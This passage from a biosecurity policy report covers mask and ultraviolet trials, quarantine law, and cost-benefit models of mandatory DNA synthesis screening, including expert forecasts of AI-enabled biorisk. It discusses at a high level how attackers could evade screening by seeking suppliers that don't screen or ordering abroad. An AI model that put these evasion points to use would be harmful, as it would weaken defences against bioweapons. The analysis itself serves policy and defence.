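| Bangladesh, 2020–21, about 342,000 adults in 600 villages | Free masks and encouragement, or neither | About 9% fewer confirmed symptomatic infections |
| Four countries, 2020–22, 1,009 health workers | N95 respirators or surgical masks | 9.3% and 10.5% infected, no clear difference |
| Norway, 2023, 4,647 adults | Surgical masks in public for two weeks, or none | 8.9% and 12.2% reported respiratory symptoms |
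| Australia, 2021–23, four care homes | Ultraviolet air treatment on or off | About 9% fewer respiratory infections, not statistically significant |

These trials measure the effect of offering people a device, not how well the device works when used properly. In Bangladesh the campaign raised the share of people wearing masks from 13% to 42%. If the effect grew in proportion, universal wearing would cut infections by about a third, though the trial can't confirm that. Health workers can also catch a virus at home or at lunch, whatever they wear on the ward. The Norwegian result is less reliable than its size suggests, because participants knew whether they were wearing masks and reported their own symptoms.

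Germicidal ultraviolet light damages a microbe's genetic material. In a hospital in Lima, researchers piped air from a ward of tuberculosis patients to guinea pigs. When the air was untreated, 35% of the animals became infected, compared with 9.5% when ultraviolet lamps were on near the ward's ceiling. This is strong evidence that the lamps disinfect air. The result in the care homes may have been weaker because people caught infections in bedrooms, which had no lamps. Newer far-UVC lamps use a wavelength that appears safer for skin and eyes, so they can shine on a whole occupied room. In a test chamber, they removed about 98% of airborne bacteria. However, they also produce some ozone, and there is still little evidence that they reduce illness in ordinary buildings.

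The Wells–Riley equation shows why clean air matters. If one infectious person shares a room with others, each person's chance of infection is

P = 1 − e^(−qpt/Q)

where q is the number of infectious doses the sick person breathes out per hour, p is the volume of air each person breathes per hour, t is the time in hours and Q is the flow of clean air. Suppose q is 20, p is 0.5 cubic metres and a school day lasts six hours. With 500 cubic metres of clean air an hour, each pupil has an 11% chance of infection, and a class of 30 would have about three new cases. Tripling the clean air, whether with ventilation, filters or ultraviolet light, cuts this to about one.

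In 2023 ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published Standard 241, which sets the amount of clean air each person should get when the risk of infection is high. The standard is voluntary unless a government writes it into a building code, and even then it would mostly apply to new buildings and renovations. Governments could pay to equip existing schools and hospitals sooner.

Governments could also buy reusable respirators before an emergency. At an assumed $30 each, respirators for 20 million essential workers would cost $600 million, about two-thirds of the stockpile's annual budget. Workers could keep them at home or at work, which would avoid the distribution problems of 2020. Food, power and water supplies depend on people turning up for work, so respirators may be among the most useful purchases a government can make against an unknown pathogen.

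### Quarantine, closures and travel limits

Quarantine separates people who may have been exposed to a disease until they fall ill or prove healthy. American states have most of the power to order it and to close schools or businesses. In 1905 the US Supreme Court upheld a $5 fine for refusing a smallpox vaccination. The federal government can detain people arriving from abroad or travelling between states if it reasonably believes they have a disease on a list set by the president.

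The courts also limit these powers. During COVID-19 the Supreme Court blocked a federal ban on evictions and a vaccine-or-test rule for large employers, finding that Congress had not authorised them. It also blocked New York's attendance limits at religious services, because some businesses faced looser rules.

The effect of closures is hard to measure because governments imposed several at once and frightened people stayed at home anyway. Brauner and colleagues (*Science*, 2021) compared 41 countries during the first wave of COVID-19. They estimated that limiting gatherings to ten people reduced transmission by about 42% and closing schools and universities by about 38%. Adding a stay-at-home order reduced it by only a further 13% or so. All these estimates had wide uncertainty ranges. Three economists, Herby, Jonung and Hanke, later concluded from a review of other studies that the lockdowns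 of spring 2020 cut deaths by only about 3%, but critics disputed their selection and weighting of studies.

Travel limits mainly delay the spread of disease. A modelling study by Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that closing Wuhan to travel in January 2020 delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only three to five days, because infected people had already left. The closure had a larger effect abroad, cutting the cases China exported by nearly 80% for a few weeks. Islands that closed their borders early, such as New Zealand, kept the virus out for much longer.

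Randomised trials are rare, but 201 English schools and colleges took part in one. Half sent pupils home for ten days after contact with a case, and the other half let them attend if they tested negative each day. Infection rates were similar in the two groups. Cheap tests can therefore replace some quarantine, if they are available early enough for a new pathogen.

School closures set pupils back. Betthäuser and colleagues reviewed 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils lost about a third of a school year's learning during the pandemic. The economic cost of closure orders is easy to overstate, because most of the people who stayed away from shops did so by choice. The economists Goolsbee and Syverson found that American consumer traffic fell by 60% in early 2020, and that legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall.

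A disease that killed one in ten of those infected would justify stricter restrictions than one that killed one in a thousand. But emergency powers can outlast their original purpose or be used for another. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree with no end date. Between 2020 and 2023 the United States used a public health order to expel migrants nearly three million times, continuing long after the virus had spread throughout the country.

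Restrictions should therefore expire after a few weeks unless a legislature renews them, and officials should publish their evidence and let courts review individual detentions quickly. Paying people in quarantine is another safeguard, and it also improves compliance. In an Israeli survey from early 2020, 94% of respondents said they would obey a quarantine order if the state made up their lost wages, but 57% said they would if it didn't.

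### Whether readiness deters attack

The Belfer Center argues that visible preparation can itself prevent attacks, which it calls "deterrence by resilience". As in RAND's strategy, the idea is that an attacker who expects to fail has less reason to try, even if nobody could identify the culprit. Regular public exercises would show that the preparations work.

The argument that preparation deters attacks is more persuasive for states, which usually want some military or political advantage, than for people who simply want to kill. Suppose preparation cut the deaths from an attack from a million to 50,000. A government hoping to cripple a rival might abandon the plan, but a group satisfied with 1,000 deaths would not. The group might also switch to a toxin or another weapon that fast vaccines can't counter. With so few attacks on record, the size of any deterrent effect is unknown.

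Officials can announce that hospitals have reusable respirators without helping an attacker, but a list of the vaccines missing from the stockpile would reveal weaknesses to exploit. General protections therefore suit public deterrence better than countermeasures for particular agents. They would also save lives if deterrence failed, so the case for buying them doesn't depend on whether they deter attackers.

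### One programme or two

Nabi thinks the US government is wrong to treat natural pandemics and deliberate attacks as a single problem. He argues that surveillance of known virus families may miss an engineered agent, and that pandemic spending displaces spending on attribution and on monitoring DNA orders and equipment sales. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, by contrast, favours one technology programme against all biological threats "no matter what the source".

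Some of Nabi's evidence is weaker than he suggests. He writes that the 2022 national biodefence strategy did not discuss attribution, but the Belfer Center cites passages in the strategy on establishing who was responsible for an attack. Spending on biodefence can also help against natural outbreaks, and the reverse is true. Smallpox vaccine bought for biodefence protected people from mpox, and Warp Speed's methods would be just as useful after an attack.

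Preparing for natural pandemics leaves gaps in defences against deliberate attacks. Smallpox no longer exists in nature and anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so a programme concerned only with natural pandemics would have no reason to buy vaccines against either. In its latest multi-year plan, ASPR spends more on pandemic influenza than on any other single threat, and ranks emerging respiratory diseases and drug-resistant infections as the highest priorities. Those choices make sense for public health, but they could displace preparations for rarer, deliberate threats when budgets fall.

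Separate agencies for natural outbreaks and deliberate attacks would duplicate factories, trials and laboratories that serve both purposes. A protected budget for deliberate threats within the existing programmes would be cheaper. It could pay for vaccines that the risk of natural outbreaks alone would not justify, and for tests of whether platforms and treatments still work against pathogens altered to defeat them.

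## Cost-benefit models and expert forecasts

A government has to decide how much to spend on each defence without knowing how likely an attack is. Cost-benefit models make the guesses behind that decision explicit, so others can dispute them. The most detailed recent models deal with DNA screening.

### How the calculation works

The simplest model multiplies three estimates to get the yearly benefit of a measure:

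B = p × H × r

where p is the yearly probability of an attack, H is the harm it would do and r is the share of the risk that the measure removes. The measure is worth having if B is larger than its yearly cost, C.

Suppose the annual probability of an attack is 1%, the harm would be €1 trillion, and a measure that removes 5% of the risk costs €100 million a year. The expected harm is €10 billion a year, so the measure saves an expected €500 million a year, five times its cost. If the probability is 0.1%, the measure saves only €50 million a year, which is €50 million less than it costs. The break-even probability is the annual cost divided by the product of the harm and the share of risk removed, which here is 0.2%.

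Modellers who are unsure of an input can give it a range. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value for each input from its range, works out the result and repeats this many times. If the probability in the example is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the measure's average net benefit is about €150 million a year, but there is a 50% chance that it costs more than it saves. A positive average therefore doesn't mean that the measure will probably save money.

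Economists put deaths and illness into H by counting the years of healthy life lost and multiplying by a standard value per year. They also discount the future, so at a rate of 4% a year, a €1 benefit in ten years counts as 68 cents today.

### Expert estimates of the probability

The probability is the hardest input to find, so modellers often ask experts. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction. Williams, Righetti and colleagues reported the results in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The main question was the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

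| Situation | Median expert's yearly probability |
|---|---|
| Without the AI advance | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| The same AI, with mandatory DNA screening and safeguards on AI models | 0.4% |

On these figures, AI multiplies the risk by five, and the two defences together remove nearly all of the increase. That reduction depends on the AI safeguards working, which is doubtful for open-weight models because anyone can retrain them.

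Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the leading model had already done so by the spring of 2025. This error is a reason to treat their risk estimates cautiously, though it doesn't show that those are wrong too. The estimates also depend on the assumption that a model with a high test score would be of real help to an attacker. The Active Site trial, which used models from 2025, found no significant gain in novices' success at the core laboratory tasks.

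Luca Righetti, who co-wrote the survey, tried to link AI test scores to expected deaths in a paper for the British research organisation GovAI, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). He assumes that AI adds ten percentage points to the chance that a science graduate could make a virus as complex as influenza. He then estimates how many people have such a degree, how many of them would attempt an attack and how much harm an epidemic would do. In his model, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker rises from about 0.15% to 1%, adding roughly 12,000 deaths a year on average.

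Dividing 12,000 by the added 0.85% gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, though in nearly every year the true number of deaths would be zero. The assumed gain of ten percentage points is also close to the upper end of the confidence interval in the Active Site result, where AI users would have succeeded about 11 points more often than the others. Those participants were novices and the models are now old, so science graduates with 2026 models might gain more, but no laboratory trial has confirmed the gain that the calculation assumes.

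### RAND's study of the EU

In March 2026 RAND published a cost-benefit study of DNA screening in the EU. It compares voluntary guidance, making screening a condition of EU research funding, and a mandate like the one in the proposed Biotech Act. It counts only the screening each option would add to what suppliers already do. The model has more than 200 inputs, covers ten years and runs 1,000 simulations.

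| Input | RAND's estimate |
|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a human-caused pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | 1% in 2027, rising as the DNA market grows |
| Harm to the EU from such a pandemic | €12 trillion to €28 trillion |
| Source of the risk | About half accidents, half attacks |
| Orders flagged by screening | 0.5% to 4% |
| Cost of checking the customer behind a flagged order | €100 |
| Research orders lost because of a mandate | 0.6% |
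| Loss to the EU from each lost order | €1,000 on average |

The model also covers smaller epidemics, attacks on farming and incidents that don't spread, but large pandemics account for most of the benefit. A 1% annual chance of €20 trillion in harm is an expected loss of €200 billion a year. The mandate's estimated benefit in 2027 is €2.9 billion, or about 1.5% of that loss. Most of the danger comes from outside the EU or does not involve an order for synthetic DNA, so a European mandate can't reduce it.

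RAND sorts attackers into two kinds. Naive attackers know nothing about screening and order from any supplier. Strategic attackers look for a European supplier that doesn't screen, then for one outside Europe, and then try other ways round the rules. Each workaround has a small chance of ruining the attack, and attackers who run out of options give up.

Accidents affect the result almost as much. RAND expects about half of them to come from laboratories already approved to handle dangerous pathogens, and screening wouldn't stop their orders. It assumes screening would prevent nearly all the rest, such as those that follow a mistaken order or an amateur's badly planned experiment.

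These are the average yearly results, in millions of euros:

| | Voluntary guidance | Funding condition | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks stopped | 1% | 6% | 35% |
| Benefit from fewer accidents | 100 | 550 | 1,800 |
| Benefit from fewer attacks | 75 | 370 | 2,300 |
| Total cost | 38 | 140 | 660 |
| Net benefit | 140 | 780 | 3,500 |
| Range of net benefit (5th to 95th percentile) | −40 to 720 | −70 to 3,250 | −400 to 14,000 |

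RAND's summary gives higher net benefits of €193 million, €1.1 billion and €4.6 billion a year. These figures match RAND's estimates for 2036, the last year of the period, when the market and the risk are largest.

A mandate returns about €6 for every €1 it costs. Moving from a funding condition to a mandate adds about €3.2 billion in benefits and €520 million in costs, so the extra spending returns about as much per euro as spending under the funding condition. The estimate of how many accidents begin with a mistaken order has little evidence behind it, but the reduction in attacks alone is worth more than three times the mandate's total cost.

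The funding condition does poorly against attackers because they can still look for a European supplier that serves only private customers. Even the mandate fails to stop about two-thirds of attacks, mostly because attackers order from abroad.

### What a mandate would cost research

Government spending on inspectors and officials accounts for less than €20 million of the mandate's €660 million cost. The largest items are lost research (€310 million) and suppliers' screening (€270 million), followed by paperwork for researchers (€69 million).

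RAND estimates that a legal duty to screen orders would raise the total cost of ordering synthetic DNA by about 20%. But DNA usually accounts for less than 1% of a research budget, so research as a whole would become at most 0.2% more expensive. Compliance staff at screening companies told RAND they expected the duty to make suppliers more cautious. Staff would eventually release 95% to 99% of flagged orders. Some researchers whose orders were refused would make the DNA themselves or move the work abroad, and others would abandon the work.

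RAND values biological research at 50 to 300 times what it costs, so any lost research counts heavily in this model. It credits the EU with a share of that value proportional to its share of the world economy. A critic who expects regulation to deter more research than RAND assumes could therefore reach a very different answer. RAND calculates that the mandate would do more harm than good if it ended or drove away more than 11% of European research, about 18 times the loss RAND estimates.

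The model may overstate the cost of checking customers. RAND prices each check at €100 but notes that some companies quote $20, so the mandate could cost much less than the table shows.

### How wrong the probability could be

RAND's 1% for 2027 is lowered from the 1.5% in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. RAND describes the 1.5% as the chance of an event about as harmful as COVID-19, but the survey asked about epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, and COVID-19 killed at least 7 million people. If only one in ten of the epidemics the experts had in mind reached that scale, the probability of a COVID-scale epidemic would be 0.15%.

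RAND's published tables suggest that a mandate would break even in 2036 at a probability of roughly 0.15%, which leaves less room for error than the 0.06% RAND reports. The benefits in 2036 are 5.6 times the costs, and they rise and fall almost in proportion to the probability, so dividing the probability by six or seven would cancel the gain. RAND's lower figure could still be right if its spreadsheet contains an effect that the tables leave out.

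On that reading, the case for a mandate depends heavily on how the experts understood the question. If the chance of a COVID-scale pandemic is 1%, a mandate is clearly a good investment, but at 0.15% it roughly breaks even. Cheaper customer checks would make a net benefit more likely, as would counting the smaller epidemics that the survey covered. About 7% of RAND's own simulations show a loss, usually because the randomly drawn probability was low.

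The model also draws on few interviews. Besides six preliminary conversations with European Commission officials, RAND interviewed three DNA suppliers, one university user and one screening expert. RAND describes these views as unrepresentative.

RAND separately estimates the effect of a European mandate if international suppliers responded by screening their other customers too. That would raise the average net benefit from €3.5 billion to €5.4 billion a year. RAND presents this as a plausible scenario and leaves it out of the main result. That seems right, because suppliers could equally well keep separate procedures for European orders.

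### The British estimate

RAND adapted its model from *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening for the UK*, a Centre for Long-Term Resilience study by Fady, Heron, Nelson and Bruns published in December 2025. The study found that mandatory screening of orders longer than 50 base pairs (the paired letters of DNA) would yield about £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent. The Institute for Progress gives the net benefit as £150 million a year over 20 years. These figures imply costs of about £60 million a year and benefits of about £210 million.

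The science minister, Lord Vallance, neither endorsed nor disputed the figures when a member of the House of Lords asked about them, according to Parallel Parliament. Hovde and colleagues expect broadly similar results in the United States, because few of the inputs are specific to Britain and larger American companies could spread their fixed costs over more orders.

The British and European studies do not independently confirm each other. They share a structure, and RAND's author list for the European study includes Richard Bruns, one of the British study's four authors. If the British model is wrong about attackers or accidents, the European one may well be wrong in the same way.

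### How many suppliers have to screen

The Institute for Progress field guide examines what share of suppliers must screen before an attacker has real trouble getting DNA. Its model, developed with the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande, is a Markov chain, which moves from one situation to the next with a set probability at each step. An attacker may give up or be arrested before ordering. Those who go ahead choose a supplier, which may not screen or whose screening may fail. An attacker who fails to get the DNA can try again unless the police intervene or the attacker gives up.

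In this model, patchy screening achieves almost nothing. Raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% makes little difference, but the benefit rises quickly once the share passes 50% to 60%. The field guide sets a target of 80% by 2030, but notes that 80% is not a threshold and that 75% would already be far better than 30%.

A simplified version shows why the benefit accelerates. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen and each of them stops 90% of dangerous orders. A single order to a random supplier then has a 72% chance of being stopped (0.8 × 0.9). That sounds high, but an attacker who could keep trying without risk would have a 63% chance of success within three orders and would almost certainly succeed in the end. Now suppose that each time a supplier stops an order, there is an even chance that the attacker is caught or gives up. If b is the chance that a supplier stops an order,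 the attacker's overall chance of success is

(1 − b) ÷ (1 − b/2)

| Share of suppliers that screen | Success if the attacker picks suppliers at random | Success if the attacker knows who doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 90% | 100% |
| 40% | 78% | 100% |
| 60% | 63% | 100% |
| 80% | 44% | 100% |
| 100% | 18% | 18% |

In the middle column, covering the first 20% of suppliers lowers the attacker's chance of success by 10 percentage points, and covering the last 20% lowers it by 26. An attacker who fails once will probably succeed on the next attempt if coverage is low, but is likely to fail again if coverage is high, and each failure brings another risk of arrest.

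The right-hand column shows the weakest-link view, in which one careless supplier defeats the whole system. Both columns use the same screening and differ only in what the attacker knows.

### Hidden car trackers and determined attackers

The Institute for Progress argues that the weakest-link view overlooks deterrence. Its main example is LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police find stolen cars. In the cities that introduced LoJack, fewer than 2% of cars had it, yet car theft fell sharply because thieves couldn't tell which cars were protected. When they stole one that was, the signal led police to them and sometimes to a whole criminal operation. An attacker who can't tell which DNA suppliers screen orders faces a similar risk.

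The comparison with car trackers may make screening look more effective than it is. Professional car thieves steal many cars, so even a small risk per theft adds up. If each theft carries a 2% chance of taking a car with a tracker, a thief who steals 50 cars has a 64% chance of taking at least one. An attacker may need only a few successful orders. Trackers also led police to the thief, while a DNA supplier that refuses an order may not report it to anyone. And car thieves can't tell which cars have a hidden tracker, but many DNA suppliers advertise that they screen.

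RAND's model is closer to the weakest-link view because its strategic attackers search for suppliers that don't screen. This is a large part of why a European mandate stops only 35% of attacks in the model.

Neither model has data on how well attackers can identify careless suppliers, which probably varies by attacker. A well-organised group might take the time to find one. A lone attacker may order from the first supplier in a search, and would be more likely to take a refusal as a sign that the police were coming. Partial coverage is therefore more useful against impulsive or inexperienced people than against patient ones.

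The target is measured in companies, so the estimate that suppliers already screen 80% of orders doesn't mean that the world has met it. Companies are the better measure because an attacker can choose a small supplier. A mandate that made only the few largest firms screen would raise the share of orders covered but remove few of an attacker's options.

Having more suppliers screen orders does little unless the screening works. In the 2023 order test, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped the order. If 80% of suppliers screened but each stopped only one dangerous order in ten, a single dangerous order would have an 8% chance of being stopped.

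### No past cases and a few enormous ones

Nobody can check a model of engineered pandemics against past cases. The Institute for Progress knows of no case in which someone used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. Even the number of past human-caused epidemics is uncertain. Many virologists suspect that the 1977 influenza epidemic came from a laboratory strain, perhaps through a vaccine trial, and the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed.

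Like the years since the anthrax letters, 50 years without a human-caused pandemic would be weak evidence about the yearly risk. The chance of such a period is 47% if the yearly probability is 1.5% and 93% if it is 0.15%, so it would favour the lower figure by only about two to one. Yet the choice between the two figures could reverse RAND's conclusion.

The totals also depend on the worst outcomes, which are the ones we know least about. Suppose that 90% of human-caused epidemics would kill 100,000 people, 9% would kill a million and 1% would kill 50 million. The average would be 680,000 deaths per epidemic, and nearly three-quarters of that comes from the 1%. An expert who changed the 1% to 2% would raise the average by about 500,000. No survey can measure such a small probability reliably, and respondents often find it hard to distinguish one in a hundred from one in a thousand.

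Several of the people who produce these estimates also want governments to require screening. The grant-maker Sentinel Bio employs the people who wrote the field guide. According to RAND, Sentinel Bio also commissioned the European study, which RAND put through peer review.

None of this makes the numbers wrong, and RAND chose a high figure for the cost of customer checks, which makes a mandate look less worthwhile. But an author who favours a measure may look harder for errors that make it seem weak than for errors that make it seem strong. The best protection is to let critics change the inputs, which is why RAND built its model as an ordinary spreadsheet. Both that model and the coverage model are available on request. A rerun by economists with no stake in screening, using their own estimates of the probability and of the research lost, would be more informative than another study by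 the same small group.

Researchers can measure some inputs instead of asking experts to estimate them. They can place test orders to see how many suppliers stop a dangerous sequence, and use suppliers' records to find out what a customer check costs and how many legitimate orders suppliers lose. Better data on those points would narrow the estimates of r and C, although p would remain a guess.

Even an accurate ratio of six to one would not show that screening is the best use of the money. RAND compares three ways to expand screening with one another and with current practice, but not with spending the same €660 million a year on respirators, sewage testing or vaccine research, some of which would also save lives in natural outbreaks.
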